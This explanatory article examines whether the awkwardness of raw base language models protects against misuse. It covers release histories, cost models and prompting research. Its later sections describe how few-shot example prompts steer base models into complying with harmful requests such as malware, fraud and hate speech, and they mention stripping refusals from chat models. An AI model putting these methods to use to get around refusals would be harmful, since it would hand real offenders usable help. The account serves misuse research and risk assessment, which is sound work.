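# Difficulty of use as an unacknowledged safeguard in raw AI models

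## What is a raw model, and why is it hard to use?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, they adjust the program until it predicts a huge collection of text well. During post-training, they train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. A raw model, which most technical papers call a "base model", has been pretrained but not post-trained.

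A raw model holds much of the knowledge that the finished product will use, but that knowledge is hard to put to work. Usability friction is the skill, time, money and hardware a person needs to get useful work out of a model, and it is high for raw models, whether the work is harmless or harmful. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a prevalent assumption that this friction protects against misuse, and they argue that it does not.

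### Predicting text and obeying a request

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of a word. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares pretraining to autocomplete. The model takes in a text bit by bit and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The training procedure then looks up the token that really came next and shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token would get a higher probability in a similar context. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the quantity

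L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it. L would be zero for a model that predicted every token with certainty. The formula has no term for a reader, a question or a task.

The first stage of pretraining for the larger version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, covered 5.5 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). A model learns a lot besides grammar by predicting text on that scale. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that poses 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. To continue the solution correctly, a model must have learned long multiplication.

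However, pretraining does not train a model to follow requests. Given a question, a raw model writes a likely continuation, as if the question were the opening of a document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) contains a harmless example, in which the prompt asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the sample OpenAI published, GPT-3, then its main raw model, responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, began its reply with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

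Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained the difference in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) by saying that GPT-3 continues the line as if it appeared on a random web page. A page with one such prompt quite plausibly has several, perhaps as a list of exercises for teachers. GPT-3's output was therefore good by the standard of pretraining, and it is no evidence that GPT-3 lacked the facts about Apollo 11. A user who understands this can write an opening whose natural continuation is the answer. Bowman's example is "The translation of 'cat' in French is", which works where a plain instruction to translate might not.

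Wang and colleagues report that when a raw model handles a plain question badly, it usually repeats the question, makes up more questions, gives background instead of an answer, or answers in a form that people don't find helpful. Some replies are as thin as "I don't know". Asked how long to boil an egg, a raw model might repeat the question, write a quiz with nine more questions about eggs, describe the history of breakfast, or say only "ten minutes". Even after answering the question, it may go on to write another one and answer that too, because the document it is continuing need not end at the first answer.

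How often a raw model fails to produce what the prompt asks for depends partly on how exacting the task is. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) studies how models describe abstract concepts, and its experiments required exactly four properties per concept. With one worked example in the prompt, two small raw models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families failed to give four readable properties in more than half of their outputs, so the prompt had to include three examples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that raw models do not reliably follow instructions without examples, and its experiments also use three.

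Some raw models answer questions so reliably that they hardly seem raw. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several raw models 500 mathematics questions with no added formatting. Another model judged whether each output was an answer, of any quality, or just more text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". They guess that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text.

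That guess is consistent with common practice. According to *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, Arcee AI's January 2026 description of a raw model it published for research, most releases called "base models" include instruction data, early alignment stages or other late-stage training. The Olmo 3 team deliberately mixed instruction data into the later part of pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. Base models therefore vary in how raw they are, and a recent one may be much easier to direct than GPT-3 was.

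That ease can disappear when the prompt format changes, though. Liu and colleagues found that one Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 38.2% across five benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% when the same questions were put in a dialogue format that did not suit it. A newcomer would have no way of knowing which format to choose. In *Base Models vs Post-Training*, Mayne recalls being the first prompt engineer at OpenAI, where colleagues asked him how to get good results from models that were "a challenge to use". Mayne enjoyed the role but thought the arrangement was terrible for everybody else.

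### From raw model to product

The path from pretraining to something that a stranger can use looks roughly like this.

| Step | What developers do | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Train the model to predict trillions of tokens of text | Knowledge and skills exist, but the user must write text that leads to them |
| Instruction tuning | Train on examples or ratings of good answers | A plain request gets an answer |
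| Safety training | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Some requests meet a refusal |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Reward successful attempts at problems, often with a program that checks the answer | Harder mathematics, code and multi-step problems come out right more often |
| Scaffold | Write software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop | The model can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step |
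| Interface | Put the model behind a website, an app or a programming interface | The user needs no hardware and little or no set-up |

Real pipelines don't fit neatly into these rows. Olmo 3's training includes instruction data early on. Helpfulness and safety training can also overlap, as in the post-training that Marks and colleagues describe, where developers reinforce helpful answers and discourage harmful ones in the same phase. Training changes the model's weights (its parameters), but a scaffold or an interface does not.

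Nearly all of the computing goes into pretraining. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted GPU-hours for Olmo 3, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. The shared base of the larger model took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The chat version took 7,128 more, and the version that reasons at length before it answers took 96,561 more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, the base cost about $2.2 million and turning it into a chat model cost about $14,000.

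The $14,000 figure understates what post-training generally costs. It leaves out one round of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which Morrison and colleagues count as part of the shared base although it benefits the chat model. They also report hours only for the final runs, but more than 91% of the computing in every post-training stage went into development (failed runs, comparisons and searches for good settings). A team can presumably skip much of this development if it copies a published recipe, but not if it has to invent one.

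Most of the extra computing for the reasoning version went into reinforcement learning. The model writes long attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Across both sizes of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning raised scores over the previous training stage by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests.

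Arcee AI's raw model is much harder to use than its reasoning model, though both come from the same pretraining run. The company warns that the raw model needs "substantial compute and expertise to fine-tune" and is not a finished conversational assistant. *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the reasoning model's description, lists tool calling, compatibility with popular agent frameworks "out of the box", and a hosted version with "No setup required".

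### Open weights, hosted access and fine-tuning

When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download the parameters, then run and modify the model if they have the hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single data-centre graphics card. Arcee AI's raw model has about 398 billion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs a server with several cards.

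With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and users send text through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the model. The provider can check what users send and what the model returns. OpenAI, for example, reviewed customers' applications before they launched, filtered outputs and monitored for misuse.

Whether a model is raw is separate from whether its weights are open. GPT-3 was raw, but paying customers could use it only through an API, as Kahn (2022) explains in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Many chat models, however, have open weights. Developers sometimes release the chat model but not the raw one. For example, Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

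Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. In its simplest form, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from different text. Developers replace the web pages with example conversations, and after enough of them, the model's most likely continuation of a question is an answer. Kahn reports that people wrote "a few tens of thousands" of these examples for InstructGPT, which was then trained on human preferences. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects last, whereas a prompt affects only the text that follows it. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can fine-tune a model without the developer's permission, but customers using a hosted model can do so only if the provider offers it.

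### Following a request and refusing one

Discussions of model safety easily run together two properties: how well a model does what a request asks, and how often it declines. A typical raw model is low on both. A typical chat model follows most requests and refuses some. Wang and colleagues name two prerequisites for misuse that match these properties. The model must be able to follow instructions accurately, and it must act on a malicious request instead of turning it down. (They take for granted that the model also knows something worth having. A compliant model with no relevant knowledge is of little use to anybody.)

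A model gives a usable answer to a harmful request only if it doesn't refuse and is competent enough to follow the request, so the rates of the two multiply. In a hypothetical example, one model refuses 5% of harmful requests but can competently follow only 10% of the rest, while another refuses 90% but competently follows nearly all of the rest. Each gives a usable answer to about one harmful request in ten. They would score about the same on a safety test that only counts usable harmful answers, even though the first model is limited mainly by incompetence and the second by refusal, which take different work to overcome.

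When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, it warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse. It said the remedy would be a model that refuses certain instructions. On this view, safety training addresses a problem that instruction tuning makes worse.

Raw models refuse harmful requests less often than chat models, but they do refuse some. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports a test of three small raw models on 100 harmful requests, each presented as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The raw models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both figures are approximate because the scoring looked for stock openings such as "I cannot". Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text may partly explain the refusals, but one of the three models, LLaMA 1, was trained on text older than ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests. Many of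 its refusals claimed inability or confusion without objecting to the request. Another raw model, Pythia, refused 13%. The models were most likely predicting what an assistant in such a dialogue would write, which would make their refusals a by-product of text prediction rather than a safeguard that someone built and tested.

Some developers deliberately make models that meet both of Wang and colleagues' conditions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes "helpful-only" models, which researchers train to comply with every request, however harmful, because ordinary chat models often refuse the questions needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Someone outside a laboratory could try to achieve the same combination by getting a raw model to follow requests, which is mostly what it lacks, or by removing the refusals from a chat model, which can already follow them.

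## Why would difficulty of use count as protection?

Wang and colleagues call it a prevalent assumption that difficulty of use protects raw models against misuse, but they cite nobody who holds it. Traces of the idea appear in what developers and journalists wrote between 2019 and 2023, though it is hard to find a developer who justified releasing a raw model by saying that people would struggle to use it.

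### What developers said about their raw models

OpenAI came closest to weighing this question openly. When it announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released them in stages over the next nine months, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November.

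*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI assessed the danger of GPT-2 being misused. The team divided possible attackers into people with little skill or money, people who could program a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. On public forums, the team found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed limited understanding of machine learning, so the team thought they were unlikely to manage more than trivial attacks. It was also still difficult to get the model to produce convincing template messages consistently without much human supervision.

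So the skill needed to use GPT-2 did count as a safeguard, but the team expected this to change. Bulk generation was laborious, which gave someone an incentive to build a public service for it, and the team warned that "easy-to-use interfaces can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors". Outsiders were already building such interfaces. According to OpenAI's timeline, Adam King launched TalkToTransformer, a website where anyone could play with the released versions, in May 2019. Other people built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord.

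Solaiman and colleagues (2019) also rejected "security through obscurity" as a future strategy, since motivated people could replicate the model whether or not OpenAI released it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Most of the findings in OpenAI's announcement of the final release are not about difficulty of use. For example, readers gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI thought this increase was small enough to favour release.

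OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), names ease of use as a significant incentive for attackers. It gives the example of a disinformation bot whose output is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%. A person still has to filter the output, which limits how far the operation can grow. If, for illustration, the bot wrote 100,000 posts a day and a person needed five seconds to check each one, catching the 1,000 bad posts would take about 139 hours a day, or more than 17 people working eight-hour shifts.

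The GPT-3 team also consulted professional threat analysts. The analysts judged that language models might not be worth much investment for state-level groups, partly because methods for controlling what the models wrote were at a very early stage. The team expected researchers to make models "sufficiently consistent and steerable" to interest attackers more. OpenAI then worked on this and announced InstructGPT less than two years later. In the meantime, OpenAI provided GPT-3 through a monitored API, so it was not relying only on the model being hard to use.

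Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), by contrast, lists a non-commercial licence and case-by-case approval of researchers who apply as the measures to "prevent misuse" of LLaMA, the family of raw models Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta did not include difficulty of use among these measures, and it advertised smaller models like these as easier to retrain and fine-tune for particular products.

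The vetting held for a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. Journalists then cited difficulty of use as a reassurance. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* said that downloading LLaMA would "do very little for the average internet user", because it was a "raw" system that took expertise to set up and had not been tuned for conversation. Stella Biderman, who directed the research lab EleutherAI, told the reporter that computing demands would be the "number one constraint". CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* likewise said that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would require "a fair amount of technical skill", but called using it for spam or disinformation "eminently possible".

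The hardware part of this reassurance soon became less convincing. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, records that by 12 March a programmer had the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. A day later someone had it running on a phone at 26 seconds per token. A 300-token answer would take 50 minutes on the first and over two hours on the second, so these were closer to demonstrations than practical tools. Biderman had also been talking about the largest version, which is more than nine times the size. Still, ten days after the leak, a phone was enough to run a version of LLaMA.

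In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta about the "seemingly minimal protections" in the LLaMA release, in a letter that appears on a U.S. Senate website. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* reports that, according to the senators, ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which someone's supposed son asks for money, but LLaMA would write it. Their comparison considers only refusals and doesn't count LLaMA's difficulty of use as a protection.

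Meta went further that July, publishing both the raw and chat weights of Llama 2. By then, the leaked LLaMA had become popular with developers, who loved that it was free (Fortune, 2024). One could read the double release as applying the assumption that Wang and colleagues describe, with refusals protecting the chat model and difficulty of use protecting the raw one. But Meta may just as well have seen no need to protect the raw model, or have expected developers who built on it to add their own protections. No public statement by Meta appears to settle this, so the release is weak evidence of what anyone believed.

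In this record, some people noticed that difficulty of use kept less skilled people away, but those who thought hardest about it, at OpenAI, did not expect that barrier to last. "Prevalent assumption" therefore seems too strong, at least if it means something that developers relied on.

### Why costs deter

The reasoning behind the assumption is respectable. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) sets it out for the case of fine-tuning. The paper imagines small non-state groups that want to carry out a chemical attack and ranks them by net benefit, which is what a group hopes to gain minus the cost of the attempt. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the hoped-for gain, but it can lower the cost if a fine-tuned model can help the group through the difficult parts. Net benefit then rises across the whole distribution,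 and an attack becomes worth trying for some groups for which it wasn't before.

Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders. States can use the same models to monitor attackers or retaliate against them, which makes attacks harder and riskier. Chan and colleagues argue that attackers gain on balance, but say they are substantially uncertain how offence and defence will compare as models improve. They also accept that 2023 models did not seem to help with chemical weapons, so their argument was mainly about later models.

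When a raw model becomes easier to use, the number of groups that start using it depends on how many had found it almost worth the effort. A rich and determined group would have used it anyway. A group that expects to gain very little won't bother even when using it is fairly easy. Difficulty therefore works best against people with moderate motivation and moderate means, and there may be many or few of them.

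Legal scholars have studied this kind of protection in the context of privacy. Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) contrasts a fence, which someone builds to keep people out, with "latent structural constraints", practical difficulties that happen to inhibit some conduct because of the current state of technology. When court records existed only on paper, for instance, anyone could read them, but compiling a stranger's history from them took days of travel and copying, so few people bothered. No statute created that protection, and it could vanish without any change in the law once the records were online and searchable. Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman's *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013) makes the related argument that information can be reasonably safe if it is hard to find or understand, even when nothing strictly blocks access.

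In Surden's terms, safety training is a fence and the awkwardness of a raw model is a latent constraint. Security researchers trust obscurity much less than privacy scholars do, but the two groups have different opponents in mind. Keeping a lock's flaw secret doesn't stop the one burglar who learns of it. Privacy scholars worry about thousands of mildly curious people, most of whom give up when something takes an afternoon. Language models face both kinds of opponent, which is presumably why OpenAI could reject security through obscurity and still be reassured by the low skill of the people on the forums.

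*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a developer has released an AI system from whether people can actually use it. It breaks the second question into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, APIs, fine-tuning and skill) and utility (such as the languages a model handles). One benefit it lists for a high skill requirement is that "layperson attackers will be unable to conduct sophisticated attacks without upskilling". The corresponding risks are that the requirement also excludes legitimate users and that attackers can take the same courses as everyone else.

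A good interface helps both subject experts with no technical background and less technical criminals. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) adds that an easy interface reduces control over risk but lets more people find a system's flaws. For example, Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of releasing it, after members of the public pointed out dangers such as disinformation. Neither work estimates how many attackers a given amount of difficulty stops, so they show that usability belongs in the analysis but not how much weight it should have.

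### A simple model of cost

A small model helps to show when friction matters. Let N be the number of people who would attack if they could, s(c) the share of them able to meet the cost c of getting useful work out of a model, and p the chance that someone who meets that cost completes all the remaining steps. Then

expected successful attacks = N × s(c) × p

The variable c measures the time, skill and money required. The numbers in the table are invented. N is 10,000 throughout, and in each row c falls to a hundredth of its former level.

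| Invented case | Cost before and after | Share able to pay, before and after | Chance p of finishing | Expected successes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is the bottleneck | $10,000 → $100 | 1% → 60% | 20% | 20 → 1,200 |
| Later steps are the bottleneck | $10,000 → $100 | 1% → 60% | 0.001% | 0.001 → 0.06 |
| Almost everyone could already pay | $10 → $0.10 | 95% → 99% | 20% | 1,900 → 1,980 |

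In the top row, cheaper access produces 1,180 more successful attacks. In the second row, where nearly everyone fails at the later steps, the same price cut produces 0.059 more, so most likely none. Friction therefore matters little in absolute terms when p is tiny. But the proportional increase is sixtyfold in both rows, and whether the small absolute increase is tolerable depends on how much harm each successful attack does. If each success in the second row caused 20,000 times as much harm as one in the first, the two price cuts would add the same expected harm.

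The debate about disinformation that followed the LLaMA leak fits these rows quite well. Writing in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years and that disinformation was already very cheap to produce, which matches the bottom row. They added in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that distribution had always been the bottleneck, so making disinformation cheaper to write doesn't make the hard step easier, as in the middle row. Schneier, in *Political Disinformation and AI*, agrees that distribution is the hard part but still expects lower prices to bring propaganda within the budget of more countries. These positions are compatible because Schneier is describing a rise in s(c), while Kapoor and Narayanan are explaining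 why p keeps the result small.

The model leaves out a lot, most seriously that p varies from person to person. People who can cope with a difficult AI model are probably better at the other steps too. Suppose that in the top row the original 100 people each have a 20% chance of finishing, while the 5,900 newcomers, who needed the easier AI model, each have a 1% chance. The expected number of successes then rises from 20 to 79, far short of 1,200. Other omissions could make the estimate too low. An easier AI model might also give useful advice about the later steps, which would raise p, and it might attract people who had never considered an attack, which would raise N.

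### Costs that one person can pay for everyone

So far c has been a burden that each attacker bears separately, and some friction is like that. Every user has to spend time asking questions and judging the answers, and everyone who runs a model privately needs a machine to run it on. Solaiman and colleagues (2025) estimate that even with its parameters stored at reduced precision, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, needs at least eight data-centre graphics cards, costing about $200,000 excluding servers.

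That price deters only people who insist on owning the hardware. When Solaiman and colleagues made their comparison in early 2025, other companies offered the same model through an API at $16 per million tokens of output, so $200,000 would have bought 12.5 billion tokens. But a hosting company can monitor requests and block an attacker's account. Hosting therefore replaces the financial barrier with oversight, which may be better for society, provided that the company is watching.

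Other costs have to be paid only once. Someone who fine-tunes a raw model to answer requests can post the result online, and everyone else then pays only to download and run it. If the modification costs F, each download costs d and n people want the model, the total is F + nd, compared with nF if each person did the work alone. With invented figures of $5,000 for the modification, $5 per download and 1,000 users, the average is $10 each instead of $5,000.

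If the work of making a model easy to use only has to be done once, difficulty is a safeguard only if it deters everyone who might do that work. Suppose each member of a community has a 0.1% chance of being able and willing to do the work and publish it. In a community of 1,000, the chance that at least one person does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In a community of 10,000, it is over 99.99%. This person need not be an attacker. King presumably built TalkToTransformer so that people could enjoy GPT-2, and the Stanford researchers who made Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, wanted a model to study.

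Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish between reducing the cost of fine-tuning and sharing it. Their examples of sharing are more cooperative, such as training one model across many people's computers or combining models that different people have fine-tuned for different skills. Either method might raise the total cost while making each participant's share affordable.

Most of what makes a raw model awkward to use can be fixed once and the fix shared. Instruction tuning, writing an interface and adapting the software to small computers each need doing only once. A prompt that works is text that anyone can copy, and Wang and colleagues' method consists of such a prompt. Hardware, running costs and the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one are harder to pass on. So even where difficulty of use deters people well today, it is more fragile than an equally large obstacle that each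 user would have to overcome separately.

### Can an accident be a safeguard?

One might object that difficulty of use should not be called a safeguard. Engineers can normally say what a safeguard is supposed to stop and how anyone would notice if it failed. Nobody made raw models awkward in order to protect anyone, and nobody tests whether the awkwardness still works as protection. Developers also spend a good deal of money removing it, because customers dislike it as much as attackers do. Calling it a safeguard might give a developer credit for protection that it never provided, and an excuse to put off building something better.

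Difficulty of use can deter people even if nobody intended it to. A river can keep an army out although nobody dug it, and a government planning a bridge should take that into account. If difficulty of use has been stopping some people from misusing a model, removing it adds risk, and an assessment that counts only deliberate protections will miss that risk. On such an assessment, OpenAI's release of InstructGPT would look harmless, or even like an improvement, because it removed no deliberate protection.

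In Surden's vocabulary, a latent constraint can be part of the description of a situation without anyone deserving credit for it, and the objection is about credit. The objection does apply to any developer that would cite difficulty of use as a reason for releasing a model, because that developer ought to know how difficult the model is to use. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) suggested comparing the time and expertise a person needs to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality with and without the model. They noted that the answer would change as tools improved, so a figure from the day of release would need updating for as long as the weights were in circulation.

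## Can a raw model be steered by prompting alone?

A raw model often fails because the prompt looks like the start of the wrong document. A user who puts a few worked question-and-answer pairs before a new question is writing the start of a better one, and the likeliest continuation is another answer of the same kind. Researchers call this in-context learning. The user joins k example questions and their answers into one text,

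D = x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₖ yₖ

then adds the new question and lets the model continue. If the examples are questions about boiling rice and roasting carrots, each followed by a short recipe, a question about boiling an egg will probably get a short recipe too, and not nine more questions about eggs. None of this changes the model's weights.

Researchers who study extremism noticed early how much work prompting could save. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with GPT-2. To get GPT-2 to imitate the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters, they had to train it on full manifestos for 10 to 12 hours, using a modest rented machine that a group without state backing could afford. The output then sounded like a manifesto whatever they asked for. GPT-3 needed only a few sample posts or paragraphs. When they asked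 it plainly about the QAnon conspiracy theory, it gave neutral and mostly correct answers. After they gave it three conspiratorial question-and-answer pairs, it answered the same questions as a believer would.

McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt, so the samples weren't rare successes. But they judged the text by reading it and didn't test whether it would persuade anyone. They also used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and considered the company's preventative measures strong. Their concern was a copy of GPT-3 without such measures.

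### Making a raw model act like an assistant

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used in-context learning to build a general assistant. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 670 words long. It describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three example answers. The same prompt goes before every question.

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL, a prompting method, on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, and had OpenAI's models rate the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B, a raw model with 7 billion parameters, scored 3.05 for helpfulness when the prompt only marked where the answer should start. With URIAL it scored 4.22, slightly above the 4.10 of Meta's own chat version. On two stronger raw models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, URIAL also beat the official chat versions on the average of all ratings. Lin and colleagues thought coding, mathematics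 and work as an agent might still require changing the weights.

URIAL made the raw models safer as well as more helpful. One of its three examples is a request for help with hurting someone, and the assistant in the example responds with sympathy, suggests alternatives and explains the ethical problem. The safety rating of Llama 2 7B rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with these three examples, and to 4.97 with eight. Llama 2 70B reached 4.88 with only the description of the assistant and one example about renewable energy. However, these refusals come from the prompt, so whoever writes it can instead describe an assistant that doesn't refuse.

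### Turning the method to harmful requests

Wang and colleagues steered raw models by prompting alone. In broad terms, they wrote a few examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and put them before each new request. They tested five raw models from 2023: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and two Chinese models, Baichuan2 and InternLM, with 7 billion each. The 240 test questions covered illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm, with 30 in each category.

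GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: relevance (how well the answer does what the malicious user asked), clarity, factual accuracy, depth (how well it supports its claims) and technical detail. The risk score is the average of the five ratings. For comparison, the team also tried a plain question, three unpolished example answers written by an older OpenAI model, URIAL, and a chat model after malicious fine-tuning. The table shows results for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models.

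| Method | 7B: relevance | 7B: detail | 7B: average of five | 70B: relevance | 70B: detail | 70B: average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 3.93 | 2.18 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| URIAL | 2.52 | 1.98 | 3.61 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Three unpolished examples | 4.57 | 2.55 | 3.75 | 4.72 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Maliciously fine-tuned chat model | 3.92 | 2.85 | 3.93 | 3.14 | 2.28 | 3.70 |
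| Carefully written harmful examples | 4.44 | 3.52 | 4.30 | 4.22 | 3.30 | 4.20 |

The carefully written examples had the highest average on all five raw models, from 3.80 on Baichuan2 to 4.30 on Llama 2 7B. They also worked in Chinese, German and French, though less well than in English. When the team replaced them with less careful examples, the average for Llama 2 7B fell to between 3.75 and 4.14, depending on the change.

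### How much do these scores prove?

Even with a plain question, Llama 2 7B scored 3.93 for relevance, so its answers usually addressed roughly what the user wanted. The examples mostly made thin answers fuller, raising depth by 1.92 and detail by 1.34, but relevance by only 0.51.

The average of the five ratings is a poor measure of danger. A refusal gets 1 for relevance, but GPT-4 can still rate it highly for being clear, accurate and well argued. With URIAL, Llama 2 70B scored 1.22 for relevance, which means it nearly always refused or missed the point, but scores of 4.99 for both clarity and accuracy helped raise its average to 3.29. The same model averaged 3.13 when given plain questions, although it complied far more often, so the average makes it look riskier with URIAL.

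The main finding holds under a stricter measure that averages only the ratings for relevance and detail, on which URIAL's refusals scored low. On the 7B model, the carefully written examples score 4.0, the fine-tuned chat model 3.4 and the plain question 3.1. On the 70B model, the scores are 3.8, 2.7 and 2.8. The unpolished examples score 3.6 on both models, so on the 70B model they provide most of the benefit without careful writing.

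The fine-tuned chat models were a rather weak baseline. Their relevance fell from 3.92 at 7 billion parameters to 3.14 at 70 billion, which suggests that the largest one was still refusing or going off topic fairly often. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can beat one attempt at malicious fine-tuning, but not that prompting a raw model is as effective as the best fine-tuning.

A bigger gap is that nobody checked whether the answers would help a real offender. GPT-4 can judge whether instructions look accurate, but it did not run the malware or try out the fraud. Human reviewers approved 87.5% of its explanations, but only after the team had revised the rating instructions until approval was high enough. The experiment also did not compare the answers with search engine results. These omissions matter more for some of the eight categories than for others, because hate speech is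 complete once the model has written it, while a convincing page about malware is still far from a working program.

Wang and colleagues say that "almost anyone" could exploit raw models in this way. That is plausible for the smaller models, since a prompt is easy to copy. But researchers who knew the literature wrote the prompt. They ran their experiments on a server with eight data-centre graphics cards and recruited no novices to try it.

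### Newer and larger raw models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on a wider range of raw models, including raw GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use through a research programme. Their main test was MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary requests with one follow-up each. GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

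| Raw model with URIAL, compared with its chat version | First request | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 vs 7.37 | 6.61 vs 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 vs 8.96 | 5.09 vs 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 vs 8.96 | 5.04 vs 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B was one of only two raw models that matched their chat versions on the first request, and both had been in the original URIAL study. The newer raw models didn't get worse at first requests, but their chat versions improved a lot. The raw models' main weakness was follow-up requests. Prompt examples that included a follow-up helped, raising the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its chat version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

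A raw model therefore remains hardest to use in long conversations. Someone who wants one abusive message may never notice the difficulty, but someone working through an unfamiliar procedure will need to ask what went wrong, and a raw model with a borrowed prompt performs worst on follow-up questions like these.

Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from its temperature setting, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. URIAL's inventors had set it to zero, so the model always picked the most likely one. With that setting and a penalty on repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first requests with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Wang and colleagues mention a temperature of 0.8. If they also used it for the plain questions, their raw models may have been easier to use than the scores suggest.

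A much smaller prompt can sometimes do the job. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied only the first two tokens of a raw model's reply and let it write the rest. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the raw Olmo 3 7B from 42% to 78%. A version with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For a question x, an opening c and the rest of the reply y, the probability of the whole reply is

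p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The second factor already favoured good solutions, but the first was small because the raw model seldom began in the right way on its own. The best opening differs from model to model, and the team found none that worked for Llama 3.1 8B. A newcomer would still need someone else to find the best opening.

### Why do raw models refuse?

A raw model may now refuse many unsafe requests, although Wang, Chen and colleagues say that raw models rarely reject a request. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the raw Olmo 3 7B on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Each was presented as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. According to an automatic classifier, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. The classifier labelled 27.3% of the responses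 to unsafe requests as harmful, and about a sixth were neither refusals nor harmful. The harmful label also covers responses that merely repeat the request or begin to comply, so fewer than 27.3% of those responses could have helped an offender.
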